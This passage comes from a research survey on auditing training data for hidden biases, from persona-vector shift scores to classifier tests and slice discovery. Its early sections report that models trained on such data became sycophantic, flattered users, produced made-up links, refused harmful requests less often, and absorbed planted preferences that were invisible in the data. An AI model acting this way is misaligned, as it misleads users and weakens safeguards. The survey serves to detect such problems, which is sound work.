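shift = average of (h_data − h_own) · v / ‖v‖

Here h_data and h_own are the hidden states for the two answers. If the dataset's answers average 3.5 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own answers average 2.0, the shift is 1.5, and fine-tuning will probably make the model more sycophantic. If the shift is near zero, the dataset's answers are about as sycophantic as the model's own.

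The researchers tested this mainly with three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Datasets with larger shifts generally produced more of the trait after fine-tuning. The method also worked on real conversations between people and chatbots, including some that an AI judge had found free of the trait. For example, romantic role-play scored highly for sycophancy.

An auditor could therefore discover that an innocent-looking kind of data causes a known problem. But the auditor has to name the problem first, because otherwise there are no instructions to give the model and no direction to measure. Preparing vectors for hundreds of traits would let the auditor check for more problems, but still only those that someone had already named.

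### Averaging hidden states to imitate training

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a three-step method to try to imitate the effect of training without building a direction for a trait.

1. Run every training example through the untrained model, record the hidden state at the last token in each layer, and average these over the dataset.
2. Ask the untrained model test questions. While it processes each question, add the dataset's average to its activations (the hidden states for that question), multiplied by a scaling factor α.
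3. Measure how much the answers change.

In symbols, the model's activation a in each layer becomes

a + αh

where h is the dataset's average for that layer. The idea is that if the examples share a faint preference for pandas, averaging will preserve it while differences between the examples cancel out. Adding the average to the activations should then push the model towards pandas, as training would.

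Wang and colleagues tested this on synthetic datasets with planted preferences for pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan and New York City. The datasets looked unrelated to these subjects. GPT-4o couldn't find the preferences by reading the data, even when told what to look for. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each one when asked for its favourite animal, leader or place.

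| Planted preference | Before training | After training | Predicted | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | +16.6 | +12.4 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | +5.8 | +7.6 |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | +89.0 | +12.6 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | −72.4 | +7.2 |

The method predicted a rise of between 7 and 13 points in all four cases. This was close for pandas and the United Kingdom, but the actual change was a rise of 89 points for Reagan and a fall of 72 for New York. The two close predictions therefore don't show that the method can distinguish a small effect from a huge one.

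Even the good predictions are less impressive because Wang and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0 to 8 and reported the best result for each case. An auditor who hasn't yet trained the model can't know which factor will give the most accurate prediction. If the best result is the one that shows the strongest preference, as their description suggests, the method could not have predicted the fall for New York, because a factor of 0 leaves the original 75.8% unchanged and the highest rate in the range can't be lower than that.

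Training on ordinary data without a planted preference reduced the New York figure even further, to 0.8%, and the method didn't predict this drop either. Compared with 0.8%, the 3.4% after training on the New York data looks like a slight increase, so the average may have contained a real preference for New York. But the method missed the much larger drop caused by training on either dataset. Wang and colleagues also reported predicted changes below a minimum size as zero, so small errors don't appear in their results.

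They also tested how often the model gave unsafe answers to 200 prompts designed to get around its safeguards. The rate was 40.75% before training, 45.40% after training on insecure code and 47.85% after training on secure code. The predicted rates were 44.85% for insecure code and 45.05% for secure code. These predictions are quite accurate, but they don't help much with deciding which data to worry about, because the secure code raised the rate at least as much as the insecure code did.

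The method took about seven and a half minutes on one graphics processor for the panda data, compared with 42 minutes for fine-tuning. With a dataset this small, a developer could instead train the model and look at the result. The time saved would matter more for large datasets, but Wang and colleagues tested only datasets made up entirely of one kind of example, and they expect mixtures to be harder.

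An auditor can calculate the average without naming a behaviour, but still has to choose which questions to ask the model and what to count in its answers. An auditor who asks only about favourite animals won't find a political bias. The auditor could instead ask the model thousands of varied questions, with and without the average added, and look for any consistent difference. This might reveal an unknown bias, but Wang and colleagues didn't try it.

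### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require the auditor to name a behaviour. It applies to preference data, in which each record has a prompt, an answer the model should learn to prefer and an answer it should learn to avoid. Developers want models to learn from the difference in quality between the two answers, but the answers may also differ in unintended ways.

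The researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find these differences. This is a neural network that breaks a model's hidden states into thousands of features, each active in only a small share of texts. A feature might respond to bold type, refusals or talk of religion. A program groups related features, counts how often each group appears in preferred and rejected answers, and searches for parts of the dataset where the difference between the two counts is unusual.

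Suppose flattery appears in 30% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected answers to physics questions, but in 12% and 11% of answers to everything else. The difference is 20 points for physics and 1 point elsewhere, a gap of 19 points. The program lists the largest gaps first, a language model writes a description of each group, and the auditor reads the descriptions and some examples. The auditor doesn't need to suspect flattery or physics beforehand.

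Bhalla and colleagues applied this to Dolci's preference data, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data to see whether the model changed as predicted. For features across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the model changed. For features tied to one type of prompt, they explained about 58%. These features are harder to predict because a type of prompt may make up only 0.1% of the data.

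The search found several behaviours that a developer would probably not want. Some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and after training on the data, models refused harmful requests less often in standard safety tests. Other preferred answers wrote questionable fan fiction, identified which benchmark a question came from, included links when the subject was sensitive, or flattered users who proposed speculative physics. All four of these behaviours became more common after training, and almost all the links the trained model produced were made up.

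This is good evidence that an audit before training can find problems nobody has named. But the researchers checked the predictions on prompts from Dolci, using the same features that had produced them. The 90% therefore measures how well the method predicts changes of the kind visible in the data, and we can infer little from it about effects in unrelated areas. If an auditor applied the method to answers with old bird names, it might well detect a preference for archaic words, but the auditor would still have to guess that the model would start talking about the telegraph.

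The results also depend on which features the autoencoder has learned and whether the auditor recognises a description as a problem. A hidden preference in lists of numbers might not correspond to any feature a person could interpret. The collection by Ye and colleagues could be a harder test, since its datasets cause behaviours that their content doesn't show. Those datasets have no rejected answers, but Bhalla and colleagues have also built a version of their search that doesn't need them.

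They used that version after trying to remove the fan-fiction problem by deleting the matching examples from the preference data. The model still became somewhat more inclined to write such stories. A search of the data from an earlier training stage then found a much larger group of similar examples.

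## Can a comparison with real data reveal a bias nobody has named?

An auditor who has a real reference set can compare it with the synthetic data without first listing attributes to check. A classifier can often distinguish the two, which shows that they differ. Finding out how they differ takes more work, and no comparison will reveal a bias that the real data share.

### Training a classifier to tell synthetic from real

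The auditor mixes equal numbers of synthetic and real items, labels each by its origin, and sets part of the mixture aside. A classifier trains on the rest and then predicts the origin of the held-out items. If both datasets come from the same distribution, the classifier should be right about half the time, because there is no difference to learn. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the idea to work by Friedman in the early 2000s. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out how much the accuracy can vary by chance.

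If the datasets do not differ, the classifier's accuracy on n held-out items has a standard error of √(1/(4n)). For 2,000 items, that is 1.12 percentage points. An accuracy of 54% is 4/1.12 ≈ 3.6 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, and a result at least that high would occur by chance about once in 6,000 tests.

With 200 held-out items, the standard error is 3.5 points, so 54% accuracy is little evidence that the two datasets differ. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 54% will pass the usual 5% significance threshold in 97% of tests with 2,000 items, but in only 30% of tests with 200. Failing to beat chance is therefore weak evidence that two datasets match, especially if the reference set is small.

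The proxy A-distance converts the classifier's error rate into a distance:

proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2 × error)

The distance is 0 for a classifier that does no better than guessing and 2 for one that is always right. An accuracy of 54% is an error rate of 0.46, which gives a distance of 0.16.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does without a classifier. It starts from a function k, called a kernel, that scores how similar two items are:

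MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(s, r)

Here s and s′ are synthetic items, and r and r′ are real ones. If pairs of synthetic customer complaints have an average similarity of 0.70, pairs of real complaints 0.50, and mixed pairs 0.55, then MMD² is 0.70 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. If the datasets matched, the three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to 0.

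Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses every item in the comparison, while a classifier test has to set aside part of the sample for training. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) says this makes classifier tests unsuitable for small datasets. But to use MMD, the auditor has to choose a kernel and a way of turning items into numbers. If those numbers don't capture brightness, MMD won't reveal that night scenes are missing.

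### A small difference can be the dangerous one

If the simulated streets had no cyclists at dusk but otherwise matched real streets, a classifier telling the two apart would do best to guess whichever source produces more of each kind of scene.

| Scene | Real | Simulated | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist at dusk | 2% | 0% | Real |
| Cyclist by day | 8% | 10% | Simulated |
| No cyclist, dusk | 18% | 20% | Simulated |
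| No cyclist, day | 72% | 70% | Real |

The classifier would recognise 74% of the real scenes and 30% of the simulated ones, so it would be right 52% of the time. On 2,000 held-out scenes, that is only 1.8 standard errors above chance.

In practice, the accuracy would probably be close to 100%, because rendered streets differ from photographs in many ways unrelated to cyclists. The missing cyclists would make no visible difference to it. An auditor could instead compare lists of the objects in each scene, but the test would then cover only what the lists include.

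The absence of rarer cases is even harder to detect. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* that nuImages, a collection of real street photographs, has 784,444 labelled vehicles, of which 42 are ambulances. If a synthetic copy lacked only the ambulances, the best possible classifier for telling real vehicles from synthetic ones would be right 50.003% of the time. An auditor would need more than a billion held-out vehicles to distinguish that from chance, whereas one who thought to check for ambulances could just count them.

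Large samples also expose differences that don't matter. With a million held-out items, a classifier that tells real from synthetic data with 50.2% accuracy is four standard errors above chance, even if the only difference is a slightly bluer sky. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) instead tests whether a difference exceeds a tolerance set in advance. However, a tolerance loose enough to ignore the sky would also miss the difference in ambulances.

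### Removing information to see what the classifier uses

Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the items the classifier labels most confidently and the features it gives most weight. Auditors can also remove one kind of information at a time and see how far the classifier's accuracy falls.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise which language model wrote a text. All the text was synthetic, generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. After training on 10,000 answers from each model, the classifier identified the source of new answers correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers then altered the text and trained a new classifier on each version.

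| Version of the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| No punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same, with words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same, with letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised | 58.1% |

Much of the difference between the models is in their choice of words, since scrambling the word order lowered the classifier's accuracy only slightly. A simpler classifier that gave each word or pair of words a weight still reached 85.5%. It associated "certainly" and "overall" with GPT-4o, and "according to" and "based on" with Claude. But the models also differ in what they write about, since translation would otherwise have lowered accuracy more.

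An auditor should therefore expect synthetic text to fail a comparison with human writing, and should focus on finding out why. Some of the habits that distinguish synthetic text also pass to models trained on it. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

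The classifiers were much worse at identifying how a model had sampled its text. Given answers that Llama wrote at five temperatures, one classifier identified the correct temperature 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that reads one answer at a time may therefore fail to detect that a low temperature has made the answers too similar.

### Asking a language model to describe the difference

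Truetsch and colleagues show a model 20 images from each of two sets, ask it to describe ten differences, and repeat this twice with new samples. A second model scores each proposed difference by how well it separates the two full sets. The images are all real, some from the web and some from driving datasets. On driving images with known differences, the top proposal received 56% of the available marks, and the best of the top five received 78%.

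They also compared pedestrians in Singapore and Boston without knowing beforehand how the two groups differed. Five of the top eight proposed differences concerned construction work, and the dataset's labels and public statistics supported all eight. A company moving its cars from Boston to Singapore might not have thought to check how well they recognise construction workers. In principle, an auditor could compare simulated pedestrians with real ones in the same way, although the study didn't include this comparison.

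The method is much weaker on rare differences. Accuracy held steady until unrelated images made up half of each set, then dropped rapidly. The 60 real scenes shown to a model over three rounds would include about one cyclist at dusk, so the model would probably not mention cyclists at dusk.

A language model asked for differences will nearly always propose some, so the auditor has to test them on fresh data. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) takes proposed differences from one part of the data and tests them on another. A second language model reads a proposed difference and a single answer, without knowing the answer's source, and scores which source the answer fits better.

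*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) scores each proposal on frequency and accuracy. If "uses more bullet points" applies to 30 of 200 held-out pairs and identifies the right source in 24 of those 30, its frequency is 15% and its accuracy is 80%. A proposal with low frequency and high accuracy could be what an auditor is looking for. Both papers compare the answers of two models, but the same tests would work for two datasets. Testing thirty false proposals at the 5% level will produce one or two apparent discoveries by chance, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold when testing many proposals.

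### Counting thousands of features

Sparse autoencoders, the feature-finding networks that Bhalla and colleagues used on preference data, also let an auditor compare any two datasets without relying on proposed differences. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one with 65,536 features. For each feature, they subtracted the share of texts containing it in one dataset from the share in the other. They tested this on real film descriptions of different genres and on synthetic answers in different tones, and the largest differences they found mostly matched the known ones. In comparisons of several models' answers, asking a language model to list differences cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

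The autoencoder can also search a single dataset for features that occur together unexpectedly. Jiang and colleagues examined 10,000 examples used to fine-tune the language model Tulu-3 and found that mathematical prompts correlated with the word "hope" in the answers. The generator of those examples was following a formatting instruction, and its solutions included the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 learned to write this sentence too, even in answers to some programming questions. A language model given the same data didn't find the pattern.

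The search covers only the features in the autoencoder, and these depend on the text it was trained on. In this case, 4,015 of the 65,536 features had no description, perhaps because the company that built the autoencoder had removed many features for harmful content. An auditor looking for harmful content might prefer a different autoencoder.

### Hiding part of each example

A partial-input test checks whether a model can guess the label without information that the task requires, and it needs no real reference set. Researchers developed it for datasets that pair two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label shows whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should usually do little better than guessing, which gives 33% accuracy if the labels are equally common. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference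 Data* (2018) found that a simple classifier did much better than that on examples written by people. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the test on ten datasets and recommended it for every new one.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that human writers had followed for one of these datasets. Classifiers that saw only the hypothesis were right 72% of the time on the human dataset and 86–96% of the time on the synthetic versions, so the bias was stronger in the synthetic data.

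Many of the labels could be predicted from single words. GPT-4 contradicted a premise about two women hiking by writing that they were swimming in a pool. It used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and 92% of its uses of "swimming" were in contradictions. Llama's neutral hypotheses often began with "Someone", a word from the example in its instructions.

Proebsting and Poliak also checked 300 examples from each source by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human dataset's, so a developer who only read samples could have concluded that GPT-4's data were slightly better.

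The same test could have exposed the cyclist company's bias before anyone thought to check for dusk. The auditor would blank out every cyclist, along with similar patches in scenes without cyclists, and train a model to predict which scenes had contained a cyclist. A model that used only the brightness of the sky would rank a scene with a cyclist above one without 61% of the time in the simulated city, but 50% of the time on real streets, where cyclists are equally common at dusk and by day.

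Good performance doesn't always indicate a fault, though. Cycle lanes do make cyclists more likely, so someone has to check which clues the model is using and judge whether they would hold on real streets. The test also reveals only clues to the label. It would miss a complete lack of child trailers, because nothing in the remaining scenes would point to them.

### The Johns Hopkins and FDA tool scores recorded attributes

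In July 2026, ICT Health reported that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had developed a tool for finding hidden biases in medical datasets (*New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*). The tool, G-AUDIT, gives each recorded attribute two scores (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025).

Utility measures how much the attribute tells about the label:

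utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. The tool also adjusts for chance and the number of categories. In the simulated city, knowing whether a scene is at dusk removes about 7% of the uncertainty about whether it contains a cyclist, while on real streets it removes none.

Detectability measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. A clinic's name may predict cancer perfectly, but a model can't use it as a shortcut unless something in the picture reveals the clinic. When a disease changes how a picture looks, the tool trains a separate model for each diagnosis. Otherwise a model might predict the attribute from signs of the disease.

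Drenkow and colleagues applied the tool only to real data, including 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labelled malignant or benign. Some of the scores are below.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

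Few people would have suspected image height first. The researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions, so the pictures must have kept other traces linked to their original height, perhaps from the camera or clinic.

Because the utilities look small, the researchers also estimated how much damage such a shortcut could do. They added an artificial mark to the pictures, gave it a similar link to the diagnosis, and reversed that link in the test. The share of malignant–benign pairs that the model ranked correctly fell by about 20 percentage points. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was easy to see and the reversal was complete.

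In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath, who helped develop G-AUDIT, gives the example of a cancer clinic whose photographs often include a ruler, so a model may learn to associate rulers with cancer. G-AUDIT couldn't score rulers in the skin dataset because the dataset had no attribute for them. At best, someone following up the high scores for year and height might have found one clinic's pictures and noticed the rulers.

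G-AUDIT can therefore flag a recorded attribute that its users didn't suspect, but not an attribute that nobody recorded. An earlier version had the same limit, although *Data AUDIT* (2023) reports that it reliably found planted biases that were nearly invisible in the images. G-AUDIT should suit simulated data well, since a simulator can label everything it controls. Experts still have to interpret high scores, because an attribute that scores high may be a legitimate predictor. For example, patients on ventilators are more likely to die, so ventilator use may be a valid input to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care.

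### A biased reference set favours biased data

In *SynQuE*, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested whether comparisons with a few unlabelled real examples can identify the best synthetic training data. They ranked synthetic datasets for four tasks, trained a model on each dataset, and scored the models on real data. The table compares the average score for all the datasets with the average for the three closest to the real examples.

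| Task | All datasets | Closest by proxy A-distance | Closest by MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial tweets | 49.6 | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| Writing database queries | 37.8 | 42.0 | 42.9 |
| Classifying images | 56.9 | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| Navigating websites | 25.8 | 25.7 | 26.5 |

The comparisons helped with tweets and database queries but made little difference to web navigation. More real examples made the rankings more reliable. For database queries, the average rank correlation between closeness to the real data, measured by proxy A-distance, and the trained model's score rose from 0.16 with 25 real examples to 0.59 with 50.

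These results can't show what happens when the reference set is biased, because the real examples represented the data the models had to perform well on. Chen and Zhong acknowledge that choosing synthetic data by similarity will favour datasets that repeat the reference set's biases, and they advise auditing the real examples first.

Suppose the cyclist company's camera cars stop recording before dusk, and the company compares two simulators with their footage. One simulator produces only daytime scenes, and the other correctly sets 20% of its scenes at dusk. If nothing else differs, a classifier can't distinguish the first simulator's scenes from the footage, so the proxy A-distance is 0. For the second, the classifier can label every dusk scene synthetic and everything else real, and be right 60% of the time, which gives a distance of 0.4. The company would choose the wrong simulator, and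 reweighting the better one to match the footage would give its dusk scenes a weight of zero.

A second real source might reveal the bias if it has different faults, but a larger sample of the same footage wouldn't. The company could compare the camera cars' footage with pictures from fixed traffic cameras before generating any synthetic data, and it would quickly see that one source has no dark scenes.

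### When there is no reference set

Without real data, an auditor can still run partial-input tests, score recorded attributes, and search for odd combinations of features, as in the Tulu-3 example. Measures of variety don't need real data either, but they don't reliably indicate quality. Chen and Zhong grouped similar items and measured how far each lay from the centre of its group. Models trained on more varied sets of tweets tended to perform better (rank correlation 0.68), but for images the correlation was −0.30. Variety can come from mislabelled or garbled items as well as from useful ones.

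Comparing the output of two generators will reveal habits that belong to only one of them, but not a gap that both share.

Published statistics can sometimes replace individual records. The cyclist company could compare its simulator with a city's hourly counts of cyclists, which would show the evening traffic without any photographs. If privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing its records, the hospital could run the classifier itself and tell the developer its accuracy and the main differences between the records and the synthetic data.

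Otherwise, the company could collect a small reference set of its own. A random sample of 150 street scenes has a 95% chance of including at least one cyclist at dusk. But the photographer would have to choose the times at random too, since 10,000 pictures taken between nine and five in June would probably include none.

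## How can an audit find the groups a model fails without a list of groups?

Comparing synthetic data with real data shows how they differ, but an auditor still has to guess which differences will harm the trained model. Once the model exists, its mistakes are better evidence. If those mistakes concentrate in one kind of case, the auditor may be able to find that group without having thought of it beforehand. Most methods for this apply to classifiers and other image models, and most need test items with known correct answers.

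### Grouping a model's mistakes

Slice discovery is a search through a model's test results for subgroups, or "slices", on which it does badly. It usually has four steps.

1. A separate model represents each test item as a vector (a list of numbers), with similar items close together.
2. A clustering program groups items that have similar content and on which the model makes similar errors.
3. A person or a language model describes each high-error cluster in words.
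4. The auditor collects new items that fit the description and measures the model's error rate on them.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes its vectors from a model trained on images and text together, which places a picture close to a sentence that describes it. It groups the data into overlapping clusters, each with its own typical content, correct answer and prediction. It can then describe a cluster by finding phrases with nearby vectors.

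Suppose the cyclist company runs this method on real photographs, where its detector finds 98% of cyclists by day and 40% at dusk. Grouping the photographs by content alone might mix the cyclists at dusk with other cyclists or with other dark scenes. Grouping them by the detector's errors as well puts the missed cyclists together, and the phrase nearest to that group might be "a cyclist in the dark". The method would not find this group in the company's simulated scenes, because they contain no cyclists at dusk.

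Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a dataset, a model and at least one group on which the model did badly. They used real photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, but created the failures themselves by making a group rare, correlating it with the answer or corrupting its labels. In some cases they also simulated the model's predictions. Domino found only 36% of the groups, though that was 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

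### A convincing description can be wrong

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these tools help people find real failures. They trained a model to detect objects in real photographs and planted no faults. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets of 20 photographs and described where they thought the model did badly. Some sets came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's mistakes. The researchers looked for photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on those photographs than on the same object in general.

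| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant. These figures cover the 136 of the 180 descriptions for which the researchers found at least 15 matching photographs.

A description that fitted most of the photographs in a set was no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on the two tools. Suppose a model misses 30% of giraffes, whether or not they are behind fences. A program that groups similar mistakes can still collect 20 missed giraffes behind fences, and anyone who looks at them will conclude that the fence caused the mistakes. Participants also interpreted the same photographs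 differently, and all three people who saw a set agreed on its description in only 25% of cases.

Confirming a description on new data is therefore essential, but it's the step researchers most often leave out. Johnson and colleagues found that in most earlier papers, the researchers described the clusters themselves and never checked whether their descriptions were true.

Another approach involves a person in the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a program selects errors and an annotator judges whether they belong to the same group. In tests on detecting toxic comments, the method identified several groups with competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available group labels.

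### Newer tools score higher, partly because they start with a list

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool, built by Apple researchers, that prompts a language model for things that might go wrong in a task, such as "bicycle at night". The tool adds ideas drawn from captions of the test images. Another model scores how well each object fits each idea, and the tool keeps an idea if errors become more common as the fit improves.

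To test the tool, three specialists studied several models' mistakes on more than 12,000 real photographs and defined 42 failing groups, half of them for object detection. On the detection groups, an average of 73% of the tool's ten best matches belonged to the right group, compared with 63% for the best earlier tool. The score fell to 62% when the tool used only the language model's ideas, and to 21% when it used only ideas from the captions.

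Most of the performance therefore came from descriptions of failures that a language model could generate without the data. This approach suits the benchmark because its groups are failures that experts could describe. The researchers also replaced every prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer, so a tool could get no credit for finding other failures. They acknowledge that automatically generated ideas may be incomplete, and that a test set with few examples of a failure may not reveal it.

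*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then bases its answer on them alone. Clustering the concept predictions behind the model's mistakes shows which concepts led to them. The paper tests this method on Waterbirds, a set of real bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with most land birds on land and most water birds on water. On average, 78–83% of the ten most typical images in a cluster belonged to the right failing group, compared with 53–72% for Domino.

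Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a score of 100% for Domino on the same dataset. One possible reason for the difference is that Konforti and colleagues kept the misleading link between bird and background in the data they searched, whereas the dataset's official validation images lack it. An auditor's data would probably contain the link too, so the lower score may be more realistic.

In Waterbirds, one of the most studied biased datasets, the tool found a more specific problem than the known one. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. One cluster of its failures came from wrongly predicting "medium size", a concept that belongs to a water bird about 94% of the time in this dataset. But the tool could identify size only because annotators had labelled 112 features of the birds.

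### Naming biases from an open list

Language models can also suggest which biases to look for when auditing an image generator. *OpenBias* (D'Incà et al., 2024) gives a language model a set of captions and asks what biases might affect each one. For "a person using a laptop", the model might suggest the person's gender and the brand of the laptop. An image generator then makes pictures from the captions, and a third model answers questions about the pictures. Because these pictures are synthetic, the method can audit a synthetic image dataset directly.

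The tool scores a bias by how unevenly the answers are spread:

severity = 1 − H / log(number of possible answers)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the answers. An even split scores 0, and the same answer every time scores 1. A generator whose nurses are 87% women scores 0.44 for gender bias, even though that share matches the American workforce.

Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues (2024), in *Say My Name*, instead look for features that a trained classifier has learned. For each class, their program selects typical images that the classifier labels correctly and others that it wrongly assigns to that class. A model writes captions for them, and the program keeps words that recur. It then represents the captions as vectors and subtracts what all the classes have in common:

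class vector = average for this class − average for all classes

The program ranks the recurring words by their similarity to the result and drops words for the class itself. If a classifier relies on hair colour to sort faces by gender, the subtraction removes "face" and leaves "blonde". A person must then decide whether each word refers to a bias or a legitimate feature.

For text, *Open-DeBias* (Rani, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to suggest biases based on 150,000 captions of real photographs and write a multiple-choice question to test each one. The test set has 473,602 synthetic questions in 31 categories, including weather and location as well as age and race. BBQ, an established test of social bias, has 11 categories. The researchers also trained small add-on modules to reduce bias in language models, using only some of the categories and hoping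 the modules would reduce biases not covered in training.

### How open is a list that a language model writes?

Nobody has to write these lists in advance, but they are limited by what appears in the captions, what the language model labels as a bias, and what the developers discard.

*Open-DeBias* used Gemini to list about nine possible biases per caption. The researchers then grouped similar suggestions, removed outliers from each group and merged overlapping groups. This removes nonsense, but it could also remove an unusual bias that appeared only a few times. Two people checked 5,000 of the questions and agreed closely. Their check shows that the questions were sensible, but not which biases were missing.

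*Bias Beyond Demographics* (2025) used an even more drastic selection. GPT-4o suggested 12,848 attributes from photo captions and rated the social impact of each from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only the 3,857 rated above 3, so GPT-4o's own ratings eliminated 70% of the attributes it had suggested.

Finer visual details are another weak point. *AutoDebias* (2025), which presents a competing tool, reports that OpenBias detected 31.1% of the biases in the paper's own test, compared with 91.6% for the new tool. It also reports that OpenBias wasn't designed for details such as spiky hair or a sleeve tattoo. The visible area of a person's hair, the bias that an earlier study found in celebrity photographs, would be even harder to detect because few captions mention it.

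In *Classifier-to-Bias* (2025), Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues remove the need for labelled test data. Their tool uses a language model to propose possible biases from a written description of the classification task, then retrieves images to test for them. This makes audits possible where no suitable test set exists, but if the language model misses a bias, the tool won't retrieve images to test for it.

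*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) partly avoids the need to name groups in advance. A language model writes varied versions of a prompt, such as nurses of different ages in different surroundings. The program then looks for versions that none of the generated pictures resemble, and for pictures that resemble none of the versions. In tests with nurses, the researchers found that one generator made most of the pictures greyscale and another often added face masks. An auditor could notice either pattern in the pictures without having suspected it. The program also rewrites the most revealing prompts and repeats the process, which extends the search beyond the initial prompts.

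### No fast method can promise to check every subgroup

Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about 3.5 billion subgroups. In 2018, Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu showed why no search, even one that avoids testing subgroups one by one, is likely to be both fast and reliable in every case.

Checking one attribute at a time can miss unfairness to people with a particular combination of attributes. For example, a lender that approves every man under 40, every woman over 40 and no one else will, if the four groups are the same size, approve half of each sex and half of each age group.

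To search for combinations, an auditor can mark each test item 1 if the model got it wrong and 0 if it got it right. A rule that predicts these errors better than guessing, such as "cyclist and dusk", then describes a failing subgroup. Finding such a rule when no rule is perfect is called weak agnostic learning. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing a class of subgroups is computationally equivalent to this problem. In the worst case, it is computationally hard even for simple classes, such as subgroups defined by attributes joined with "and".

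Real data are rarely the worst case, and ordinary learning programs often find failing groups quickly. Once a program has found a group, anyone can check whether the model fails on it, so companies can also pay outsiders to report such groups. But if the program finds nothing, it may still have missed a failing group.

The size of a group matters too. The theory counts a failure by

(group's share of the population) × (difference between the group's rate and the overall rate)

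The detector finds 40% of cyclists at dusk, compared with 86.4% of all cyclists. Cyclists at dusk are 20% of the total, so multiplying the gap by their share gives 0.20 × 46.4 = 9.3 points. In the earlier example, the detector finds 30% of cyclists with child trailers, compared with 95.3% of all cyclists, but they are only 4% of the total, which gives 0.04 × 65.3 = 2.6 points. An audit that ignores anything below 5 points would catch the failure at dusk but miss the one with trailers, even though the detector finds a smaller share of cyclists with trailers. Without such a limit, an audit would flag many tiny groups whose error rates are high by chance.

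### Data alone may not separate a shortcut from a cause

Some training methods try to correct a bias without group labels. Ciranni and colleagues describe one that trains a model briefly, assumes the examples it gets wrong are those that contradict the bias, and trains again with extra copies of those examples. This often works when the shortcut is easier to learn than the real pattern, but if the real pattern is easier, the method may emphasise the wrong examples.

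In 2022, Lin, Zhu, Tan and Cui proved that this difficulty is general. If a dataset mixes several sources and doesn't record which source each example came from, no method can learn which features will remain reliable without extra information or assumptions.

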